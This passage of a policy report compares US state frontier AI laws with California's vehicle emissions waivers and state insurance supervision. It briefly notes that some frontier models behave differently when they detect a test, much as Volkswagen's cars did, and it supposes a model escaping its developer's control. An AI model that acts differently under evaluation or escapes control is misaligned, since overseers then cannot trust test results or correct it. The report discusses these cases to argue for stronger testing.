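The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found that government's own use of AI was the most common subject of that year's bills, with 223. Earlier laws were similar. *Six Years of Proposed AI Legislation Across the United States* found that most of those enacted from 2019 to 2024 regulated how agencies or businesses used AI, created study groups, or updated education and job training. Legislators have also had little success with broad laws covering many uses of AI. Nearly 20 states considered one in 2025, but when KPMG (2025) reviewed them, only Texas had enacted its bill, and Virginia's governor had vetoed another.

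In 2026, states were most active on companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. Brennen counts more than 100 bills and 14 laws on them. States also passed at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI, and others on pricing, mental health and fake intimate images.

Only two of the 159 laws that New York University counted in 2025 (1.3%) were frontier laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Illinois added SB 315 in July 2026. Of the other states' measures, Connecticut adopted only whistleblower protection for frontier developers' employees. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, passed in September, regulate verifiers and auditors, not developers.

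The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is more convincing for chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes chatbot rules as increasingly fragmented, and Brennen finds that Republican-backed bills are more likely to require strict age checks and parental supervision. Several frontier developers run popular chatbots, so they must follow these laws too. But the difficulty of complying with 14 chatbot laws is a poor reason to get rid of a rule that requires developers to report runaway models.

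### How bills spread

State legislators often copy each other's bills. Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* summarizes SB 3312, an earlier Illinois bill that included nearly every part of California's SB 53, even a consortium like the one California created to plan its public computing cluster. SB 3312 stalled in May 2026, while SB 315, which had the same title, passed. Most of the 14 chatbot laws build on two that California and New York enacted in 2025.

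Legislators also meet to compare drafts. Colorado's AI Act and a similar Connecticut bill came out of a working group led by Connecticut state senator James Maroney and convened by the Future of Privacy Forum. More than 200 legislators from over 45 states eventually joined. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a mostly conservative group of legislators and businesses, publishes model AI bills for states to adopt. State legislators were copying model bills long before they took up AI. In 2019, *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity found that over eight years legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied largely from model texts, and that more than 2,100 had become law.

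Advocacy groups and companies also push bills from state to state. Three advocacy groups, including Encode, sponsored SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic approved of the Illinois law, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. A developer that must already comply with California's law has good reason to want the next state to use the same text.

Copying lets a legislature with few experts use wording that others have already debated. It also spreads mistakes. All three frontier laws share the narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which Cal OES read as excluding the July attack. The wrong section number in Illinois's records exemption is an easy error to make when adapting another state's text.

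There appears to be no systematic study of the quality of state AI laws. The closest is *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), which examined reports by state AI committees. It found committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published reports. The reports generally gave more attention to AI's benefits than to its risks, which they discussed briefly and in little detail. The researchers study how people interact with computers and judged the reports partly by that field's concerns. A weak committee report also doesn't necessarily lead to a weak law, but the findings suggest that many states would struggle to write a frontier AI law from scratch.

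### Short sessions and small staffs

Many legislatures have little time to improve a bill. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* notes that Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold only one regular session every two years. The Texas session lasts at most 140 days. After the July 2026 attack, Texas legislators could not have closed a gap in their laws before January 2027 unless the governor called a special session.

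Staffing varies just as much. By an older NCSL estimate, full-time legislatures have about 1,250 staff on average and part-time ones about 160. California, New York and Illinois have full-time or nearly full-time legislatures, as do Michigan and Massachusetts, which have considered frontier bills. Having such a legislature probably helps a state take up frontier bills, though these are also mostly large states, and California is where the developers are.

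### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed a far-reaching AI law before it was ready to apply it. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite reservations, and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Companies would have had to take reasonable care to keep AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, medical care and other important matters. A business using such a system would generally have had to assess the system's effects every year, tell people when it contributed to a decision against them, and let them appeal.

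A state task force reported in early 2025 that businesses and consumer groups still disagreed about basic terms, including which decisions the law should cover. A bill to revise the law failed that May. In August, during a special session called mainly to close a budget gap, legislators postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026. When xAI sued in April 2026, almost two years after Polis signed the law, the attorney general had still not finished the regulations. Legislators replaced the law with the narrower one the next month, so the original never took effect.

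CAID (2026) counts 13 Colorado laws mainly about AI, so the state wasn't new to the subject. But its 2024 law would have applied to a very large number of employers, lenders and other businesses, many with no AI experts. The frontier laws are much easier to put into effect because they apply to a handful of companies that already write safety documents.

California began enforcing SB 53 before funding the staff to carry it out. The law took effect in January 2026, but the governor requested the ten positions for a budget year that began in July. Illinois allowed more time for its hardest requirement, a yearly audit, which starts about 18 months after Governor Pritzker signed the law.

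### Do the frontier laws conflict?

The technology trade association CCIA (2026) warns that inconsistent state definitions, duties and enforcement standards raise costs and create legal uncertainty. But under the three frontier laws, a developer can avoid most of these problems by following the strictest rule on each point, for example by publishing all its risk summaries in the machine-readable format that Illinois requires.

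If states could give emergency orders, developers would be more likely to face a true conflict, where obeying one state means disobeying another. Suppose California ordered a developer to shut down a model that hospitals in New York relied on, and New York ordered the developer to keep it running until the hospitals had a replacement. Neither state could overrule the other, so a court would have to decide while the model was still running.

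Michigan's bill, HB 4668, shows how states' definitions of a covered developer could diverge. It uses spending instead of computing power, covering a developer that has spent at least $100 million on AI, including at least $5 million on a single model. Phillips-Robins and Singer explain that an auditor would check each year whether the company had complied with the law and its own safety protocol, but the company would not have to report incidents. The legislature had not passed the bill by July 2026, and the bill will lapse at the end of December if lawmakers don't act.

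The largest developers would probably meet both definitions. At $2 an hour for each chip, training a model with 10^26 operations would cost roughly $56 million, far above Michigan's $5 million threshold. But a company that spent $120 million on many smaller models might face a yearly audit in Michigan and have no duties under the other three laws. Reason Foundation warns that if another five or ten states wrote their own definitions, developers could end up following a dozen different sets of rules.

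### What one company would file after one incident

Suppose a developer with customers in all three states discovers at 9 a.m. on a Monday in March 2027 that it has lost control of a model. The model has changed drug doses at a hospital and injured a patient, and other patients are still in danger. This clearly counts as a critical safety incident in all three.

| Deadline | Recipient | Law |
|---|---|---|
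| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | A suitable authority, such as the FBI | All three |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Office within DFS | New York |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Emergency management agency | Illinois |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Attorney general | Illinois |
| Tuesday two weeks later | Cal OES | California |
| None | None | Michigan's bill |

One urgent call to the FBI might satisfy the 24-hour rule in all three laws. The company would then have to file four written reports, but they could be almost identical because the states require the same few facts. Adapting a one-page statement for four recipients might take an afternoon. Federal officials and European regulators may also expect to hear about the incident.

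Later requests would probably take much more work. Three attorneys general could each demand documents and interviews from the same engineers, who might still be fixing the model. Each attorney general could also seek a separate penalty for the same failure to follow a safety framework.

The burden would grow if many more states joined. If all 50 copied Illinois, a developer would have to file 100 incident reports within 72 hours, and 200 summaries of internal risk every year. Data breach laws have already spread to every state. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to notify people about stolen personal data, and by 2018 every state had one. The laws share a purpose but differ in detail. Florida, for example, generally gives a company 30 days to notify people, while Texas gives it 60. Companies have coped, often by paying specialist lawyers, and Congress has never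 replaced the state laws with a single rule.

### The $600 billion estimate

The largest published cost figure also comes from CCIA, which estimated in 2025 that a ten-year pause on state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion from 2026 to 2035, according to S&P Global. CCIA attributed the savings to cheaper government purchases and to higher tax revenue from an AI productivity boom.

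This estimate covers gains to the federal budget, not what companies spend on compliance, and it assumes that state rules would hold back a great deal of economic growth. The federal government collects about 17% of national output in taxes, so if nearly all the savings came from taxes, the economy would have to produce about $3.5 trillion more over the decade, or roughly 1% of its output. State laws that seriously delayed the use of AI in hospitals, banks and offices might conceivably cost that much, but reporting rules for a few developers almost certainly wouldn't.

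If six developers each spent $5 million a year on each of the three frontier laws, which is probably far too high an estimate, the total over ten years would be $900 million, or 0.15% of CCIA's figure. Costs could rise if more companies qualify, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says the number of qualifying companies could increase rapidly by 2030.

Estimates for other kinds of law have similar weaknesses. In 2022, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated that separate privacy laws in all 50 states could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. About 20 states have passed broad privacy laws. Nobody seems to have published an independent estimate of what the frontier laws cost.

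### Scarce experts and the strictest state

Dividing experts among states may do more harm than the extra paperwork does. If six developers send the same quarterly summaries to three states, and a specialist needs two weeks to assess each summary, the states will use about three specialists for work that one could do. The extra salaries would hardly matter to a state budget, but few people have the skills. A single team of 15 could include separate experts on biology, hacking and loss of control, with someone always on call. Three teams of five would find that much harder. This is a good argument for pooling staff, but preempting state laws would help only if another regulator hired those people and had the power to use them.

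Critics also object that the strictest state can end up setting the rules for the whole country. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as many companies did with Europe's privacy law. An Illinois law could then shape how a model works in Ohio, whose voters had no say in that law. For now, the main effect on Ohio residents is that they can read an audit summary. The objection would be much stronger if a state delayed a model's release or limited its abilities, because a developer might not make a separate version for the rest of the country.

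### Evidence that the laws are converging

State frontier AI laws have so far become more alike. Before New York amended the RAISE Act, CCIA complained that its threshold for serious harm differed from SB 53's and that its deadline for reporting incidents was much shorter. The amendments removed the difference in thresholds. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls the change a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California.

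Governor Hochul proposed California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and only for those that had definitely occurred, but New York's legislative leaders negotiated a return to 72 hours, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Illinois then adopted 72 hours as well. When legislators learn from one another like this, state rules differ for a while before the other states catch up.

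California and Illinois have also limited fragmentation within their own borders. KPMG notes that California's law overrides local rules on the same subject adopted after January 1, 2025, and that Illinois bars its cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

All three laws have clauses that could let a federal report replace a state one. Cal OES and New York's DFS office may designate a federal rule or guidance document if its reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, while Illinois's agency "shall" designate federal rules that qualify. In New York, a developer that relies on a designated federal rule must send the state a copy of each federal report when it files the report, and breaking the federal rule counts as breaking the state law.

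These clauses have done little so far, because Cal OES does not appear to have designated any federal rule and the other two laws are not yet in force. A federal deadline of 15 days, as in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, would probably satisfy California but not New York. The clauses also apply only to federal rules, so a report to New York doesn't count in California even if it contains everything California requires. The states could remove much of the repeated paperwork by accepting each other's reports.

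### Can several regulators catch what one misses?

Supporters of overlapping oversight argue that a second regulator may notice what the first one missed. If three regulators each missed 40% of violations, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss only 6.4%. But their mistakes will often be related, because they will receive the same summaries from the same companies and apply nearly the same definitions. A company that decides an event isn't reportable in California will probably decide the same in New York. As the laws converge, states lose some of the benefit of having several regulators.

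Differences in how jurisdictions define a reportable incident can help, because one may learn of an incident that another's rules exclude. OpenAI notified European authorities about the July attack, although Cal OES considered it outside SB 53. But European rules have gaps too. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May, and the Institute for Law & AI suggests that uncertainty about what the rules cover may be part of the reason.

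Even with identical definitions, regulators can differ in how they read them and how hard they investigate. In August 2012, for example, while federal agencies were still investigating the British bank Standard Chartered, New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) accused it of hiding about $250 billion in transactions with Iranian clients. The bank settled with DFS within days for $340 million, then paid another $327 million that December to settle with federal and local authorities over largely the same conduct.

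## What does California's record on vehicle emissions show?

In 2015, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) helped catch Volkswagen, which had been cheating on federal and state emissions tests of its diesel cars for about six years. California began regulating car exhaust before the federal government did, and carmakers in Michigan, Germany and Japan have designed engines around its rules. In 2025, however, Congress took back part of the state's power to write these rules.

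### Twenty-three years from smog to standards

On July 26, 1943, the air in Los Angeles stung people's eyes so badly that some suspected a Japanese gas attack. Officials blamed factories at first, and in 1947 the county set up a district to control their pollution, but the smog persisted. In the early 1950s, the Caltech chemist Arie Haagen-Smit found that sunlight was turning fumes from cars and refineries into ozone. Carmakers resisted the idea, and in 1953 Ford told a county official that exhaust dispersed quickly and did not pollute the air.

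In 1959, California's legislature ordered the state health department to set air quality standards and work out what controls vehicles needed. A new state board then began testing pollution control devices. A 1960 law would make controls compulsory once the board had approved at least two devices. Carmakers said they could not be ready before the 1967 models. In 1964, the board approved four devices made by outside companies, and the carmakers soon announced that they could meet the limits on 1966 models with their own technology. The board could challenge the carmakers' timeline because it had its own test results.

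California's 1966 models were therefore the first in the country to face exhaust limits, 23 years after the smog attack. In 1967, the legislature created CARB by merging the board with the health department's air pollution staff, and Haagen-Smit became its first chair.

### The waiver

Carmakers had argued that California was a special case. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) recounts that the industry asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own. Congress gave the federal government power to regulate vehicle emissions in 1965. In 1967, it barred states from setting their own standards but let California ask for a waiver.

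The exception covers any state that had adopted exhaust standards before March 30, 1966, which only California had done. Its supporters in Congress argued that the whole country would benefit. Senator George Murphy of California said the state would act as "a testing agent", according to federal judge Beryl Howell's opinion in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. The prediction held up well, as the first federal standards borrowed heavily from California's, and California required onboard computers that detect faulty pollution controls two years before Congress did.

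A standard now goes through four main steps:

1. CARB's staff hold workshops, estimate costs and publish a draft, and the board votes after public comment. A typical exhaust standard combines a number, such as grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, with a test procedure for measuring it.
2. California asks the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a waiver, and the EPA holds a hearing and takes written comments. California must have determined that its standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones. The EPA can refuse only if that determination is arbitrary, if California doesn't need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if they are inconsistent with the federal law's own requirements, which cover matters such as technical feasibility and lead time.
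3. Carmakers test their vehicles and apply to CARB for certification. They supply most of the data, but CARB can run its own tests before and after the cars go on sale.
4. Other states may copy the standard under Section 177 of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1977. They don't need the EPA's permission, but they must copy it exactly and give carmakers two years' notice.

Exact copying means carmakers never face a third standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry learned to operate under two sets of rules, but no more than two.

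The EPA has rarely refused California a Clean Air Act waiver. According to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025), the state has received more than 100 waivers and similar approvals since 1967. The EPA refused one request, in 2008, and withdrew one waiver, in 2019. Both decisions concerned greenhouse gases, and the next administration reversed each one.

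By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had copied at least some of California's standards. Together with California, they accounted for 39.7% of new cars and other light vehicles. California alone accounts for roughly 11%, so the other jurisdictions more than tripled the reach of its rules. The political scientist David Vogel named this kind of spread the "California effect".

### Engineers, laboratories and fees

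CARB has roughly 1,900 positions, about 190 times as many as the governor requested for SB 53. Many of its staff work on factories, fuels or climate programs, but even a tenth of them would be a large team by the standards of state AI oversight. CARB recruits under the same civil service rules that make it hard to hire AI specialists, but it has had decades to train people, and carmakers don't outbid it for staff by nearly as much as AI developers would outbid a state agency.

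CARB tested vehicles for about half a century at a laboratory in El Monte, near Los Angeles. In 2021, it opened a replacement in Riverside that cost about $419 million, including $154 million from Volkswagen's penalties. CARB also receives money from vehicle registration fees, certification fees paid by manufacturers, and the state's carbon market. Its total budget can exceed $2 billion, but this overstates the cost of supervision because CARB passes much of the money on as grants for cleaner vehicles.

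### How Volkswagen got caught

In 2013, a nonprofit called the International Council on Clean Transportation wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars could run cleanly under strict American rules. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. Both Volkswagens passed the official test on rollers at CARB's laboratory. The engineers then put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads, including a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle and back in the Passat.

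On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The limit was 0.07 grams per mile, so the Jetta emitted about 1 to 2.5 grams per mile. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so instrument error was an unlikely explanation for the high readings.

The university published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen attributed them to technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and that December it began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update. A regulator that relied on company reports could easily have closed the case then, with a plausible explanation and a promised repair in hand.

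In May 2015, CARB's engineers started testing cars that had received the update. They designed a new roller test that repeated one part of the official test. When the engine started, the updated cars used more of the fluid that breaks down nitrogen oxides than before, but the dose was too small to keep emissions from climbing as the test went on. The equipment was hot enough to work properly, so a cold engine could not explain the result. CARB presented its findings to Volkswagen in July, and CARB and the EPA refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation.

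In August, a Volkswagen employee told CARB about the cheating, against supervisors' instructions. The company formally admitted it on September 3. Its software detected official tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully ran the pollution controls only during those tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2016, Volkswagen agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion to settle the main American claims.

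CARB could not have done this from documents, because Volkswagen's documents were false. It needed cars the company had not prepared, a test the software didn't recognize, and engineers who could explain why emissions rose. It also needed the power to keep the next year's models off the market, which gave Volkswagen a reason to stop stalling.

But a university project that cost less than $100,000 found the problem first, after CARB and the EPA had certified the cars for years. This is a good argument for letting outsiders test products, even in a state with a very capable regulator.

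### Results and costs

A team led by Carsten Warneke of the University of Colorado Boulder found in 2012 that the concentration of some of the main smog-forming chemicals from vehicles in Los Angeles had fallen by about 98% since the 1960s, although gasoline use had nearly tripled. University of Southern California researchers followed three groups of children in the region as the air improved. The share of 15-year-olds with abnormally weak lungs fell from 7.9% in the first group to 3.6% in the last.

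CARB deserves only part of the credit, because federal and local rules also cut pollution. Its share is hard to estimate because Congress and other states kept copying California, so no place with ordinary American cars was free of California's influence and could serve as a comparison. California also still has a serious ozone problem. In a 2024 decision that Howell quotes, a federal appeals court noted that the state had seven of the country's ten worst areas for ozone.

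CARB has also misjudged technology. In 1990, it required that 2% of large carmakers' California sales in 1998 be zero-emission cars, rising to 10% in 2003. Batteries were not good enough, so CARB dropped the first stage in 1996 and later weakened the rest.

California's 2022 rule was much more ambitious. Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025) says the rule would have raised the required electric share of new cars from 35% in 2026 to 100% in 2035. The regulator, CARB, estimated costs of about $210 billion through 2040 and benefits of about $301 billion, but these estimates depended on future battery and fuel prices. In 2024, about a quarter of new cars sold in California were electric or plug-in hybrids, and the share was much lower in some states that had copied the rule.

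### Did one state choose for the whole country?

Critics thought the 2022 rule let California decide what other Americans could drive. A spokesperson for Senator John Barrasso called such rules "back door attempts by California to impose a nationwide EV mandate" (Guillén, 2026, *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw*). A carmaker that must stop selling gasoline cars in a large part of its market has less reason to develop new ones for anyone else. It may also cover losses on electric cars in California by raising prices in Texas, where buyers can't vote in California's elections.

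However, the legislature or regulators in each of those states chose to copy California, and Congress had expressly allowed them to. Texans could still have bought gasoline cars after 2035, though perhaps from a smaller selection.

The objection is stronger for greenhouse gases than for smog. Mountains trap polluted air over Los Angeles, but a ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a car emits it. The EPA relied on this difference when it refused the 2008 request. California replies that wildfires, a long coastline and scarce water make it unusually vulnerable to climate change.

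Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that Congress has good reason to override a single outlier state only if its rule is flawed and likely to become the national standard. California's 2022 rule plausibly met the second condition, since so many states were following California. Whether it was flawed depends largely on how much weight one gives climate change and CARB's forecasts.

### Losing the waivers

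In February 2025, the EPA sent three California waivers to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets a simple majority in each chamber cancel a new federal rule if the president agrees. The waivers covered the electric car rule, a similar rule for trucks, and limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy trucks. Nobody had used the act against a waiver before. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, and the Senate parliamentarian had both concluded that the act didn't apply to waivers, according to California's complaint in *California v. United States* (Climate Litigation Database). Congress voted to cancel the waivers anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12.

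California and ten other states sued the same day. The EPA answered, "California lost a vote in Congress. That does not violate the law" (Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California’s Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025)). No court has decided the main question yet. The parties spent part of the past year arguing over who could join the case, and an appeals court ruled in July 2026 that groups representing carmakers and dealers could.

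In 2026, the EPA revoked the federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles and sent Congress six older California approvals, one of them from 2009. Judge Howell blocked the first four submissions on September 2. The EPA had long said that waivers were not rules, and she wrote that it was now asking her to engage in "Orwellian doublethink" (Shepardson (2026), *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). Senior Republican senators have asked an appeals court to overturn the decision, but the Senate has effectively run out of time to vote on those four, according to Shepardson (2026), *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*.

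| California approvals | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Electric cars, electric trucks, nitrogen oxides from trucks | Congress voted to cancel them in May 2025 and Trump signed the resolutions in June; the states' lawsuit is pending |
| Three for older greenhouse gas limits on cars | Howell's injunction protects them; an appeal is pending |
| Lawn mowers and other small engines | Same |
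| Ships at berth, harbor craft | The Senate voted to cancel them on December 3; the resolutions went to Trump |

The Senate voted in December to roll back California's rules for ships (51–46) and harbor craft (50–39), according to Ship & Bunker's *US Senate Votes to Roll Back California's Shore Power Rules* (2026). When the House passed the same resolutions in September, the World Resources Institute's *Statement* (2026) said ports and businesses had invested billions of dollars in cleaner equipment. Companies that comply early can therefore lose money when a state's authority proves insecure.

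A future president also could not simply restore the canceled waivers, because the Congressional Review Act bars an agency from reissuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law.

The threat of federal refusal was enough to change what states did. Alston & Bird's *California Clean Vehicles Rules* (2026) reports that CARB withdrew its waiver request for a rule on truck fleets in January 2025 because it expected the incoming administration to refuse. Washington, Vermont and Oregon have since taken steps to stop enforcing some of the standards they copied from California. CARB has readopted its earlier car standards while it works on new ones, which it probably won't propose for several years.

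CARB had tried to protect its standards with a contract. In 2023, truck makers promised to follow them even if a court struck them down, in return for more time to comply. After Congress acted, four of the truck makers sued to escape the agreement, and a judge partly blocked it in October 2025. The United States also filed a complaint, in which it called California's use of the agreement "a stunning act of defiance." A state that hoped to replace a preempted AI law with voluntary commitments could face similar legal challenges.

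### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Bommasani and colleagues hoped that California's AI governance could "set a trailblazing example with worldwide impact", much as its car rules did. California's large market helps in both cases, and the state has an extra advantage with AI because most leading developers are headquartered there. Murphy's idea of a state as testing agent also applies to AI, since federal drafts have borrowed from SB 53.

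For years, many carmakers responded to California's rules by building separate versions of their cars for the state. AI developers are less likely to train a separate model for one state, so any California rules on how companies build models could spread even further than its car standards did.

Anyone with the right instruments can check whether a car emits more than 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, but there is no accepted unit for the risk that an AI model will escape its developer's control or help make a pathogen. States can measure computing power, but that is more like measuring a car's engine size than its emissions. Without an agreed unit, an AI regulator would have to defend its choice of test as well as the result.

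A state could buy access to a released AI model and try to get around its safeguards without asking the developer, much as the West Virginia engineers tested cars on public roads. It can't do this with models that a company uses only internally, and the developer can change a released model overnight. Some frontier models also behave differently when they detect a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, though nobody has to program them deliberately to do so. CARB's answer, a test that the product has not encountered before, still makes sense, but a state would need specialists to design one, and no state can yet refuse to certify a model that fails.

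Congress has not given states authority over AI like that in the Clean Air Act waiver. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal regulation is strongest in model development, a national industry where the federal government is building its own expertise. Congress could still copy the 1967 bargain by setting a federal standard, letting a state with an existing law go further, and letting other states adopt identical rules. But California might find it hard to show "compelling and extraordinary conditions", because a runaway model could do as much damage in Ohio as in California.

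Without a federal grant of authority, state AI laws have one protection that California's car rules lacked. Congress could cancel the car rules by simple majority under the Congressional Review Act because they depended on a federal agency's approval. SB 53 needs no such approval, so Congress can't use the Act against it, and a bill overriding it would ordinarily need 60 votes in the Senate.

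## Could states supervise AI developers jointly, as they do insurers?

Congress let California go beyond the federal rules on cars, but it left nearly all insurance regulation to the states. An insurer that sells policies nationwide answers to 50 state regulators, who have spent more than 150 years working out how to coordinate their supervision.

### Why insurance belongs to the states

In 1869, the Supreme Court ruled that an insurance policy was not interstate commerce, which kept the federal government out of insurance regulation. The Court reversed itself in 1944, in a case about insurers accused of fixing prices across the South. Federal antitrust law now applied to insurance, and many state insurance laws and taxes looked open to challenge under the Commerce Clause.

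Congress responded with the McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945. Under the act, a federal statute doesn't override a state insurance law unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. The act also limits federal antitrust law where states regulate insurance. In 1946, the Supreme Court upheld a South Carolina tax that fell only on out-of-state insurers, because Congress had permitted it.

A similar act for AI would remove most doubts about preemption and the Commerce Clause, but not about free speech. Congress could still take the power back, as it partly did when it set national rules for health insurance in 2010.

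### The commissioners' association

State regulators founded what is now the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) in 1871. Its members are the chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, Washington, D.C., and five territories. The association is a private nonprofit that cannot license or fine an insurer. According to the NAIC's *Budget* page, decisions about regulation and enforcement "remain with the regulators in each jurisdiction."

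For 2026, the NAIC (2025) budgeted $186.3 million in spending and 576 staff positions, 278 of them in information technology and about 169 in financial and market regulation. It expected $175.2 million in operating revenue:

| Source | 2026 budget |
|---|---|
| Fees for filing financial data | $51.6 million |
| License fees and administrative services, largely tied to the licensing of insurance agents | $37.9 million |
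| Valuing insurers' investments | $36.3 million |
| Transaction filing fees | $25.7 million |
| Publications and data | $17.9 million |
| Meetings, training and other | $3.2 million |
| Dues from the states and other members | $2.6 million |

Dues provide only 1.5% of the association's revenue, or about $46,000 per member, and most of the rest comes from the insurance industry. A small state can therefore use the work of several hundred specialists for less than the cost of one employee. The association has proposed spending $204.1 million in 2027.

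### How the shared system works

Committees of state officials write model laws, which each legislature can pass, change or ignore. To get states to pass the important ones, the association accredits their insurance departments. A team from outside the state reviews each department every five years, checking whether the state has passed the required laws on insurers' finances, employs enough qualified people and examines companies on time. Accreditation gives other states a reason to trust the department's work instead of repeating it.

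Insurers file their financial statements in one standard format, and every state can see them in a shared database. InvestmentNews also lists shared systems for filing prices and policy forms and for paying state premium taxes. The association's analysts look for unusual numbers, and a group of experienced regulators from several states questions the home state of any large insurer that seems to be in trouble.

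The home state then has a formula that tells it when to act. Risk-based capital is the amount of money an insurer should hold given its particular risks, such as bad investments or higher claims than expected. Because these rarely all go wrong together, the formula doesn't simply add them up. If two independent risks would require $120 million and $160 million separately, the insurer needs √(120² + 160²) = $200 million for both. Half of that, $100 million, is its "control level":

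- Below $200 million in capital, the insurer must give its regulator a plan to recover.
- Below $150 million, the regulator must examine the insurer and can order it to make changes.
- Below $100 million, the regulator may take over the company.
- Below $70 million, the regulator generally has to.

If the insurer fails anyway, each state's guaranty fund pays policyholders in that state, often up to $300,000 per claim, and bills the surviving insurers. Insurers therefore have a financial reason to want regulators to catch a reckless competitor early.

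### One insurer's examination

Suppose an insurance group owns a life insurer based in Iowa and a smaller home insurer based in Illinois, and sells policies in 40 states. Each home state supervises its own insurer's finances. Iowa is the group's lead state because the life insurer is larger.

Iowa announces the examination in the shared system and invites other states to join. Its examiners interview the group's executives and check what the two insurers share, including computer systems and investment managers. Illinois sends an actuary to check whether the home insurer has set aside enough money for claims. The other 38 states send nobody. The company pays the examiners' costs.

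The home insurer has $840 million in capital and a control level of $400 million, a ratio of 210%. The Illinois actuary finds that the insurer has underestimated future claims by $80 million. Its actual capital is $760 million, or 190% of the control level, so it must give Illinois a recovery plan. Iowa checks whether the life insurer has made the same mistake. Florida, one of the 38, reads the report and relies on it, but still reviews the home insurer's prices in Florida and handles complaints from Floridians. If Florida thought Illinois was being too lenient, it could suspend the home insurer's license to sell in Florida.

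### How well has it worked?

States built much of this system under the threat of losing their authority. Several large insurers failed in the 1980s, and a House subcommittee led by John Dingell investigated why regulators had reacted so slowly. The association adopted its accreditation standards in 1989 and accredited the first states the next year. Dingell's 1990 report, *Failed Promises*, blamed several problems, including poor information and weak coordination among states.

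All 50 states are now accredited, but the association has limited power over a state that does not meet its standards. In 1993 it suspended New York's accreditation because the legislature had not passed some of the required laws, but New York continued to regulate some of the country's largest insurers.

The near-collapse of American International Group (AIG) in 2008 exposed a different weakness. The federal government committed up to $182 billion to rescue the company. The best-known losses came from a unit that sold protection against mortgage defaults, which state insurance regulators did not supervise. A federal agency oversaw the parent company and later admitted that it had underestimated the danger. But AIG's state-regulated life insurers were also in trouble, which defenders of state regulation often leave out. They had lent out bonds in return for cash, which AIG had put into mortgage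 investments. When the borrowers wanted their cash back, AIG needed about $44 billion of the federal money to repay them. State officials had been pressing AIG to shrink this lending program before the crisis, but they hadn't moved fast enough.

Relying on a company's home state also lets the company look for a lenient state. In 2013, New York's DFS reported that New York-based life insurers had moved $48 billion of obligations to their own subsidiaries, mostly in places with looser capital rules. DFS called this "shadow insurance" and asked other states to stop approving it, but it couldn't force them to.

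States adopt model laws unevenly unless something compels them to act. In 1999, Congress threatened to create a national licensing body for insurance agents unless a majority of states simplified their own licensing within three years. Enough states did so in time, although California and Florida had still not done so a decade later.

Critics also say the association is too close to the industry. The Center for Public Integrity found in 2016 that half of the 109 commissioners who had left office in the previous decade went to work for the industry. Industry money pays for most of the association's work, and companies use their right to comment on how it is spent. According to the NAIC's *Summary of Comments Proposed 2026 Budget*, a trade group for mutual insurers cautioned against expanding the association's staff and national expertise. The association went ahead with 17 new positions, so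 the industry evidently doesn't always decide the outcome.

The complaint about accountability is harder to answer. Many states require insurers to follow the association's accounting manual as it changes, so officials from other states can alter an Ohio insurer's duties without a vote in Ohio's legislature. The association is private, so public records laws generally don't apply to it. Its defenders reply that its members are public officials whom voters or governors can remove, that it holds public hearings on its budget, and that Ohio can change its own law at any time.

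### A recent test of speed

The association's work on AI gives some idea of how quickly 50 states can act together. In 2023, a committee with members from 15 states began drafting guidance on insurers' use of AI, according to the NAIC. The full association approved a model bulletin that December. The bulletin reminds insurers that existing insurance laws apply to decisions they make with AI (NAIC, 2023).

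Alaska adopted the bulletin less than two months later, on February 1, 2024 (NAIC, 2026). The National Law Review's *State Regulators Address Insurer's Use of AI* (2024) counted 11 states that had adopted it by June 2024. Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* counted 24 by April 2025, plus four with related rules. New York wrote its own guidance instead.

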